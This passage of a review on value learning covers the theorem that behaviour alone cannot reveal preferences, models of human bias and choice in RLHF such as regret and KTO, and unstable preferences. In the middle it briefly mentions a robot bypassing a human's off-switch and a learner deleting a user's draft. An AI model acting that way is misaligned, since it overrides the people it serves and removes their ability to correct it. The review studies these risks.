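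Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that any explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle which behaviour counts as irrational, and people disagree about that both between and within cultures. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it's false, the sensible explanation is only about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity still can't pick it out.

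The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and every other pair takes pages to write down, but choosing that language would require already knowing which pair is true. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, since a learner could use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

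### What more evidence could add

People still manage to work out what three-year-olds want, and one way is to change the situation. In a second study, with 128 three-year-olds, Carlson and colleagues hid the treats in boxes and varied what was on top. With real treats on top, the children chose the smaller amount 49% of the time. When a picture of a mouse stood for two treats and a picture of an elephant stood for five, they chose the smaller amount 69% of the time. The pictures presumably didn't change how many treats the children wanted, so seeing the treats probably caused their mistakes.

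This is good evidence of an error, but it relies on the reasonable assumptions that the children wanted the same thing in both versions and answered sincerely when asked which amount they preferred. The experiment counts against the hypothesis that a girl wants fewer treats and reasons perfectly, because she would then have asked for two at the start. It doesn't count against the degenerate pairs or the reversed one, because they are built from her complete policy, which already includes what she does with mice and elephants and what she says when asked. Carlson and colleagues also scored pointing at the smaller tray as correct, so they assumed that children want more treats when they measured error.

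Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions*. These assumptions distinguish behaviour that expresses a person's values from behaviour that is a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a version of the philosophical gap between is and ought. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must already share many such assumptions.

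Evidence from inside a person's head could narrow down the possibilities further. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a full house. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she'll probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

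Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell whether she wants to win or lose. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it's above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it's below one half. But the reader has to know which quantity in the procedure represents the chance of winning. Brain data need interpretation too, because they lack the labels a programmer might have given such quantities.

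*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* proposes inferring some values from other values, which could greatly extend a partly known set. This approach doesn't avoid the theorem, because it assumes that people's values fit together rationally, which is a claim about the planner.

### Does this matter in practice?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

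Christiano explained that predictive accuracy, the usual standard in machine learning, gives no guidance here. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard, which requires a model of their errors. Christiano therefore considered the error model "the main affair" rather than a detail to add later. He doubted that cognitive science would provide one and thought it much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

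The problem can be ignored in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, because simple models of human error work well there. Christiano doubted that such models would work for designing a city or running a company. The theorem is also not a problem for a system that only has to match a human expert, because the system can copy the expert without knowing what they want.

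Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even a correct account of someone's errors can give a machine a reason to take control away from that person, much as the robot in the off-switch game had reason to bypass a human who erred too often.

### Learning the errors from data

One response is to let the learner work out people's biases, under assumptions much weaker than a specific list of errors. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They were worried about the consequences of assuming the wrong bias. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late because she underestimated the work. A learner that attributed her behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that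 she can do it again.

Shah and colleagues accepted that learning requires assumptions, so they made two. The first was that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They tried two versions of the second, one in which the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and one in which the person is close to optimal.

They tested the idea on six simulated agents that moved around small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was unbiased. One was short-sighted, one was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one was not confident enough. The last two were tempted by nearby rewards, but only one of them foresaw the temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions. From 8,000 demonstrations, a neural network learned how the agent planned, and the learner then inferred the rewards. The table shows the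 share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the agents of each type.

| How the learner models the agent | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to plan with random errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
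| Network starts out near-optimal, then learns the planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| The same without the near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact near-optimal planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. Without the near-optimal start, the result fell to almost nothing, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests. The learner needed some basis for inferring that the agents were trying to get the rewards rather than avoid them.

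Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. This holds for the agents without noise, for which an exact planner scored 96% even though it ignored their biases. But the exact planner did very badly with the noisy agents, so whether the conclusion applies to people depends on how noisy they are.

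It isn't clear that the successful methods would work on people. The method with the best average needed to know the rewards behind 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. To use it to learn human values, someone would have to say what people really want in most of the cases before the learner could start. The same obstacle makes β hard to measure. Shah and colleagues also admit that it is a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, since someone may be careful with money and careless about their health.

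### How wrong can the human model be?

Armstrong and Mindermann allow for any planner, however bizarre. A designer with a nearly correct model of human behaviour might still hope to infer nearly correct values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examined mathematically what happens when a person's behaviour follows a different model from the one the learner assumes. They scored the error in the inferred reward function from 0, if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does, to 1, if it ranks them in the opposite order.

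Their most surprising result concerns the discount rate, which measures how much value a reward loses by coming later. If the learner's assumed rate differs even slightly from the person's, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

For example, suppose a person values a point tomorrow at 0.90 points today, but the learner assumes 0.91. Now consider a reward function that gives 910 points for entering a particular room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it the next day. The learner calculates that these cancel out, since 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so it expects them to have no effect on behaviour, and no observation of behaviour can rule them out. But for the person, losing 1,000 points tomorrow is equivalent to losing only 900 today, so every visit is a net gain of 10. If both amounts were a thousand times larger,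 the reward function would fit the data equally well, but the room would outweigh everything the person cares about.

Estimates of people's discount rates vary a good deal between studies, as Skalse and Abate note, so designers should expect errors of this kind. Better measurements would reduce the mismatch, but the theorem applies to any mismatch that remains.

The rationality parameter β is an exception. If a learner knows exactly how often a person makes each choice, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, as in the fruit-and-cake example, and does not change the ranking of policies. Overestimating β did harm in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations because their learners had only a limited sample of behaviour.

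Skalse and Abate also proved that very small changes in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred values under the logistic rule, or any other model in which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards. For example, someone who picks fruit over cake 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but telling them apart would take an enormous number of observations. Confusing the two does little harm in this case, since someone who barely prefers fruit loses little by getting cake. The error score still counts the reversal as the worst possible mistake because it ignores the size of rewards.

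These theorems show that a bad reward function can fit the data, not that a learner would choose it. A learner whose prior favours moderate rewards would assign a very low probability to a room being worth hundreds of thousands of points. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate reward functions for this reason, but they warn that the true one must remain among them. Ensuring that takes some knowledge of what people value, so findings about what those values are can partly make up for an imperfect human model.

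### Armstrong's reply

To make value learning possible, Armstrong and Mindermann proposed looking for a small set of normative assumptions that would let a learner infer the rest from data. Armstrong later turned this into a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine does most of the inference and people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining preferences.

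The central assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models of the world. When someone imagines two situations that differ in one respect and judges one to be better, as in "I'd rather be rich than poor", that judgement counts as a *partial preference*. Because these judgements are part of how a person thinks, and not just of what they do, the theorem about behaviour does not apply to them. Armstrong acknowledges that defining preferences this way is a choice that no fact about the world forces on a designer.

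The method treats people's judgements of their own errors as part of its data. If someone wishes they were more generous or less biased, it uses this preference about their preferences to give some of their other preferences more weight and others less. It also corrects for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks the relationship would make him happy and respected, the machine records happiness and respect as what he values, and steers him away from the relationship if he is wrong. In the tray experiment, a child who groaned "I wanted the five!" would be telling the learner what she values and that her pointing was a mistake.

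The machine then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. Preferences about unfamiliar or extreme situations count for less. Armstrong wanted an adequate utility function rather than an elegant one, and put the chance of reaching safe AI this way at a little over 10%.

People's judgements about their own errors aren't stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cited evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they overlook many of their own biases. The agenda tries to limit this by using short hypothetical questions that disturb a person's state of mind as little as possible, but this helps only if the preference existed before the question was asked.

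Critics also object that the agenda assumes one theory of the mind when psychology offers several. A designer who followed Freud, for example, would divide the mind into different parts and might infer different values for the same person. Each theory could be consistent, so consistency doesn't show which one to use. Critics therefore want designers to treat the theory of the mind as a separate input and support it with psychological and neuroscientific evidence.

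Armstrong answers that two different theories might well produce different utility functions, but he doubts that either would be dramatically wrong. Researchers could test part of this by building learners on rival theories and comparing their conclusions. If the conclusions differed a lot, it isn't obvious how researchers would choose between them. Some commentators on the agenda hold that people have no "actual" preferences apart from a model of them, and that researchers should try to model people as they want to be modelled. On that view, a theory could predict behaviour perfectly and still be the wrong one to build into a learner if the people it describes reject it.

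## Does a better model of human choice make a better learner?

Behaviour alone can't show which of someone's choices are mistakes, so a designer has to get assumptions about human error from somewhere else. Psychologists and economists have catalogued for decades how people procrastinate, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. Since 2015, several research groups have built such findings into the learner's model of human choice and tested whether the learner improves.

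### People who give in to temptation

The logistic rule treats every departure from a person's values as a random error. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected that many departures are systematic, as when people smoke every day while wishing they could quit.

Evans and colleagues used a model of impatience called *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward that is d steps away counts for only this fraction of its full value:

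1 / (1 + k × d)

The number k measures how impatient the person is. The fraction falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a person's preferences can reverse as time passes. With k = 1 and delays in days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth about $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (about $3.23). On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

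In the study's main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but eats at a donut shop on the way. Suppose donuts are worth 10 when she arrives and −6 one step later, while the café is worth 3 on arrival and 3 one step later. The café is worth more in total, 6 to 4. When Alice is ten steps from the shop and twelve from the café, the café also looks slightly better to her, by 0.45 to 0.41. At the door of the shop, though, the donuts are worth 7 to her and the café, still two steps away, only 1.75.

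Alice is *naive*, because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar values but is *sophisticated*. She knows she would change her mind at the shop, so she takes a longer route to avoid it. A learner that assumes mistakes are random explains both walks poorly, because Alice passed up a nearer branch of the same donut shop and Beth's detour looks like a waste of time.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that assigns probabilities to many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and updates them all together. In one test, it observed three trips by the same person, who ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by Beth's detour. It assigned a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts, because the person chose them more often.

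Nobody can check what an invented character wants, so Evans and colleagues compared the learner with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% said the character preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is hardly evidence of agreement. Results were clearer from a group of 120 who had already seen the character choose the café on earlier trips. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two routes.

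People without that background gave different explanations, such as that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch, or that Beth was heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The learner also ranked false beliefs of this kind above temptation as an explanation. Its inferences about others therefore seem to be much like people's. But people can be wrong about each other, and Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human guesses.

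### When a bias is informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided this difficulty by simulating the people and setting their rewards. They started with the equation that a perfect planner uses to calculate the value of each situation, then changed one part at a time. Changing the probabilities produced optimists and people who overestimate their control over events. Changing the discounting produced short-sighted people. A learner that knew the exact bias then tried to infer each person's reward function from 64 candidates, in 20 small random environments.

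Chan and colleagues found that, given enough data, every type of bias they tested except a loss-averse distortion of rewards made the inference more accurate at some strength. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

The fruit-and-cake example shows how this can happen. If someone always takes the better option, a learner can infer only which option that is. If they instead pick fruit 73% of the time, a learner that knows β can also work out how much better fruit is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour carries no information about the reward function, while behaviour that follows the logistic rule identifies it completely.

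The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever reward function they had, so the learner learned almost nothing about which one it was. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if their reward function put enough weight on speed, and otherwise merged. Their behaviour gave the learner about half of the information it needed to identify the reward function.

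A person's bias helps a learner only if the learner knows about it. When the learner assumed the logistic rule instead, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't considered a larger one further away. The learner then infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

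However, the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that used the logistic rule. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem, which offers no useful guarantee if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong. Their theorem concerns the worst reward function that fits the data, while Chan and colleagues measured average performance over a short list of moderate ones.

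Each simulated person had a single bias, while real people have many at once. The study is therefore a good reason to investigate human biases, but it doesn't show that any existing model of them is accurate enough to use.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Research on RLHF raises a similar question about comparisons. When a task takes many steps, annotators usually compare two short clips of behaviour. Developers typically assume that people's choices depend on each clip's *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip:

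P(A over B) = logistic(return(A) − return(B))

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so this is the familiar logistic rule with β = 1. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their model uses each clip's *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour:

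regret(A) = V(start) − [return(A) + V(end)]

P(A over B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A))

V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. The formula applies when actions have predictable results, and a second version removes the effect of luck when results are unpredictable.

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal on a grid and each step costs 1. Two clips both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In clip A the agent walks towards the goal and ends three steps away, and in clip B it walks in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the first model predicts an even split. The regrets are different:

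regret(A) = −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0

regret(B) = −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

The probability of preferring A is therefore logistic(4), or about 0.98, which is surely closer to what people would say.

Knox and colleagues proved that if people's comparisons followed the regret model, an unlimited supply of them would identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The partial return model doesn't guarantee this. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step would turn the penalty of 1 into a gain of 1. The two clips have the same length, so the difference between their returns wouldn't change, and neither would the predicted choices. But the best policy would be to wander forever without reaching the goal. Adding ten to the rewards for both fruit and cake did no harm because nothing followed that choice, whereas on the grid the agent controls how many steps it takes.

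Gambles cause a related problem. Suppose a safe action yields nothing, while a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking for a prize of 11 but not for 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with the higher return will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so their answers don't show whether to gamble. Under the regret model, a prize of 11 makes even a losing gamble preferable to playing safe, because gambling was the right decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are trained and asked.

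To test which model describes people better, the researchers recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. After removing people who misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred to hit a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

Each model's score was its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people actually gave. A coin toss scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 54% and 57% for people's answers. Neither model predicted people especially well, even allowing for the answers that two clips were equally good, on which no model can beat a coin toss.

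The better model produced a better learner when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under partial return. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The test conditions favored partial return, since the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help it. Without those clips, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

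In this report's terms, the study supplies a constraint but no content. The participants had learned the rewards beforehand, so it shows how people turn known values into answers but not what they value.

### What annotators think the machine can do

The regret model compares each clip with perfect behaviour, but the machine may never behave perfectly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a direct route along the edge of a cliff or a longer one well away from it. An annotator who imagines a flawless driver will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives clumsily, learning from that preference could send it off the cliff. The paper therefore replaces V with the reward that the annotator expects this machine to collect.

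To test whether such beliefs affect people's answers, they showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

Each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. People who saw the crash wrote more critically about the car's skills, which suggests that the video changed their beliefs about the car. It may also have made them more nervous about driving in general.

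A simulation tested how much an annotator's false beliefs about an agent matter. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and the simulated annotator held a belief about how often it moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, the average return was 7.9 with an annotator who knew this and 3.5 with one who thought it did so half the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.4 with an annotator who knew this and −8.5 with one who thought it never did.

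Underestimating the agent therefore led to worse results than overestimating it, the reverse of what the cliff road example suggests. When 10% of the agent's moves were random, believing it was perfect did better than the accurate belief, by 3.1 to 1.5. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators how the current version of a model behaves between rounds of training. That seems sensible and easy to do, but their figures don't show that accurate beliefs are always best.

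### Prospect theory as a training method

The most widely known attempt to build psychology into the training of language models uses *prospect theory*, which Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from that point, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. In experiments with monetary gambles, a gain of z dollars was worth z^0.88 to the median participant, and a loss of z dollars was worth −2.25 × z^0.88. Winning $100 was worth about 58, and losing $100 was worth about −129.

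Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), turned Kahneman and Tversky's model of human choice into a loss function, the quantity that training reduces. Most rival methods need pairs of answers, but KTO needs only a label marking a single answer as good or bad, which is cheaper to collect.

For each labelled answer, the method first calculates r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to give that answer now than before training. It then estimates a reference point z₀, which is the average of r over everything the model might say. The value of the answer is

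v = λ_good × logistic(c × (r − z₀)) if the label is "good"

v = λ_bad × logistic(c × (z₀ − r)) if the label is "bad"

and training increases v. The setting c determines how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs determine how much good and bad answers count. Making every answer to a prompt more likely is impossible, and making the model's outputs drift in a crude way raises z₀ as well as r. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

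Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In Llama models, KTO alone beat DPO alone at all three sizes tested, clearly at two of them. In the smaller Pythia models, the two methods did not differ significantly. In Mistral-7B, KTO beat DPO even when it used only one answer per prompt, which meant 72% less data.

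These results show that the loss function works, but it is much less clear that the psychology explains why. Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the formula and tested each version on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, good and bad answers weighted equally | 53.5% | 52.6% |
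| KTO without a reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO, value levels off for gains but not losses | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO, value never levels off | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO, bad answers weighted twice as heavily | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO, good answers weighted twice as heavily | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The reference point and the levelling off both helped, which is consistent with prospect theory. Loss aversion, probably the theory's most famous claim, did not help. The default version leaves it out, and the version closest to the human figure of 2.25, which weights bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, did much worse. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers at least as much total weight as bad ones. They also left out prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities, because annotators never see the probabilities of a model's possible answers.

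The paper gives a simpler explanation for the levelling off. When r is extreme, v is almost flat, so the example barely affects training. If the model has learned to strongly avoid an answer labelled "good", the label may be wrong, and KTO mostly ignores the example. This would be useful no matter who supplied the labels. The feedback behind the table was synthetic, so the biases of human annotators can't directly explain the gains. The tests also measured whether answers to problems were correct, which differs from measuring what people value.

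Ethayarajh and colleagues still think that such methods work partly because they reflect human biases. But they are almost certain that people judge text differently from monetary gambles, and they leave open which value function describes judgements of text. Measuring that function and then building it into the loss would test the psychology much better.

### Giving biased answers less weight

A more direct approach is to look for biases in individual answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the logistic rule but give each comparison its own β. A language model reads the question, the two responses and the annotator's choice, then estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The learner uses

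β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that is 20% likely to be biased gets a β of about 0.95, and one that is 80% likely to be biased gets about 0.05.

The leading example is a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three annotators make this mistake and one doesn't. With the same β for everyone, the reward model favors the majority's answer. With the values above, the three mistaken answers have a combined initial pull of about 0.15 on the reward model and the correct one has a pull of 0.95, so the model favors the correct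 answer. The method bases an annotator's weight on the chosen response, not the question, so an annotator who avoids the mistake keeps nearly full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions that psychologists or AI researchers had designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 questions about eight biases, and the CogBias dataset has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29. They turned each question into a pair consisting of the correct answer and a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a language model on these labels and measured how often it answered correctly:

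| Model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with a fixed β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| Trained with β adjusted for bias | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the untrained model was significant for CogBias but not for BRU, which had only 21 test questions. When Horter and colleagues raised the share of biased labels to five in six, the adjusted model still scored 53.5% on CogBias. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

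The very poor results with a fixed β are unsurprising, since any constant β makes the learner follow the majority of labels. The experiment shows that varying β can let a learner succeed even when most labels are wrong, provided that there is some other way to identify the wrong ones.

In these experiments, that something was the language model acting as judge. On BRU, it rated the biased answer as more biased than the correct one 98% of the time. On CogBias, a smaller judge did so 82% of the time, after the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct its errors. The trained model's score was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases on which this judge was more than 85% accurate, but at most one point higher for the four on which it was close to guessing. Most of the useful information seems to have come from the judge, so a developer might do about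 as well by asking the judge for the answers.

The labels were also simulated, and every question had a known right answer, which the researchers used to choose k and θ. Real annotators' mistakes may be harder to spot, and questions about values seldom have a known right answer. Calling a choice biased involves a normative assumption, which is easy to defend in Linda's case but much harder if someone spends their savings on a wedding. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

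Lowering β also discards information, because it treats biased choices as nearly random even though a biased annotator errs in a predictable direction. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that a learner with the right model of the bias could benefit from that regularity.

### Training people to fit the model

All of these methods change the learner to suit people. Chan and colleagues suggested that researchers might instead train people to act in more informative ways. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with comparisons in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They wanted people's answers to follow whichever model the learner assumed, partial return or regret, without changing what people valued.

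The researchers used the delivery game again and tried three interventions. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip. This is possible only when researchers already know the rewards, so it served as a proof of concept. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose. The third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

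| Intervention | Intended model | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to use it | Partial return | Yes | No, they got worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
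| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Teaching people to use partial return made their answers fit that model better but made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the second result to the model's failure to identify rewards. People can therefore follow a model closely and still teach the learner badly if answers that fit the model leave out information the learner needs.

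For practical use, the most important test is whether training carries over to a new game, because a developer can't teach annotators the rewards of a task whose rewards are still unknown. Participants learned the method in the delivery game and then compared clips from a game with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, so fatigue is a plausible explanation. They also had less room to improve. Even without training, people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return, which supports Knox and colleagues' original finding.

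In the new game, the rewards learned from the regret group improved even though the group's answers hadn't moved towards the model, so better conformity can't easily explain the improvement. Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the first experiment, which had about forty. The researchers also judged the improvements in learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. The last column of the table is therefore weaker evidence than the one before it.

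The effects of wording were also hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending to make people consider lucky and unlucky outcomes. The question instead significantly moved answers towards regret, which ignores luck.

For now, these differences matter less for ordinary chatbots than for machines that carry out long tasks. Annotators of language models usually compare single responses, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the competing models of human choice are largely the same in that case. The participants in their study were also given fixed rewards to apply, so changing the question could change only how they applied them. When annotators answer from their own values, changing the question might change the preference itself, if they had one before they were asked.

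## Do people have stable preferences to learn?

A value-learning system that treats every answer as a measurement of a fixed reward function assumes that the person had a preference before being asked. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested this assumption since the 1960s and found that it holds up well for some questions and badly for others.

### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many Americans changed their answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He suggested that, on some issues, people either have an opinion that never changes or have no opinion and pick a side at random each time. Researchers call the random answers *non-attitudes*.

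The third interview provides a check on this model. Suppose 30 out of 100 people switch sides between the first two interviews. Random answers change half the time, so 60 people must be answering at random and 40 must have an opinion. The switchers' answers in the second interview should then be useless for predicting their answers in the third. The 70 people who didn't switch include 30 who repeated a random answer by chance. Half of those 30 should switch in the third interview, so 55 of the 70 (79%) should give the same answer again. People's answers fitted the model almost exactly on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers to other questions fitted less well, and later critics blamed much of the instability on vague questions.

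Non-attitudes can mislead a learner that pools many people's answers. Suppose 40% of annotators firmly prefer response A to response B, and the other 60% pick at random. A wins 70% of the comparisons, so a learner using the logistic rule infers the same thing as it would if everyone mildly preferred A.

### Answers that depend on the question

A person's firm answers can also contradict each other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had 261 male undergraduates choose between the two bets in each of several pairs and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a likely but modest prize, such as an 80% chance of $5, and the other a less likely but bigger prize, such as a 10% chance of $40. Students who chose the safer bet often bid more for the riskier one. Experienced gamblers playing for real money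 in a Las Vegas casino did the same.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people who are bidding start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, whereas people who are choosing have no such starting point. They didn't think this was necessarily irrational. But no reward function can rank the safer bet both above and below the riskier one. Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, because the contradictions are mostly in one direction. A developer who combines comparisons with numerical ratings, as if both measured the same reward, could run into the same problem.

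People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that everyone would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although the two versions describe identical outcomes.

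A learner that pooled the answers because the outcomes are identical would find that about 47% of people chose the first programme. It would infer that people hardly care which programme they get, which is true of neither group. A reward model that reads text could instead mistakenly learn to reward the word "save".

Slovic later argued that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever is salient at the time, rather than retrieving one from memory. Psychologists call such a preference *constructed*.

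### Questions that people read differently

A question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues (2004) found that this failed for a survey question about how much say people had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. People in China reported more say than people in Mexico, where voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for seven decades. King and colleagues also had everyone read the same short descriptions of fictional people and rate how much say each one had. Chinese respondents gave higher ratings than Mexican respondents did, so the two groups were evidently using the scale differently. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two countries.

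In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about RLHF. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. A learner would treat their disagreement as a difference in values, and might give each of them a personalised model when the developer should have asked a clearer question. Repeating the same question wouldn't expose the problem, because each annotator could apply their own reading consistently.

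### What annotators' ratings contain

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | Typical sign | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
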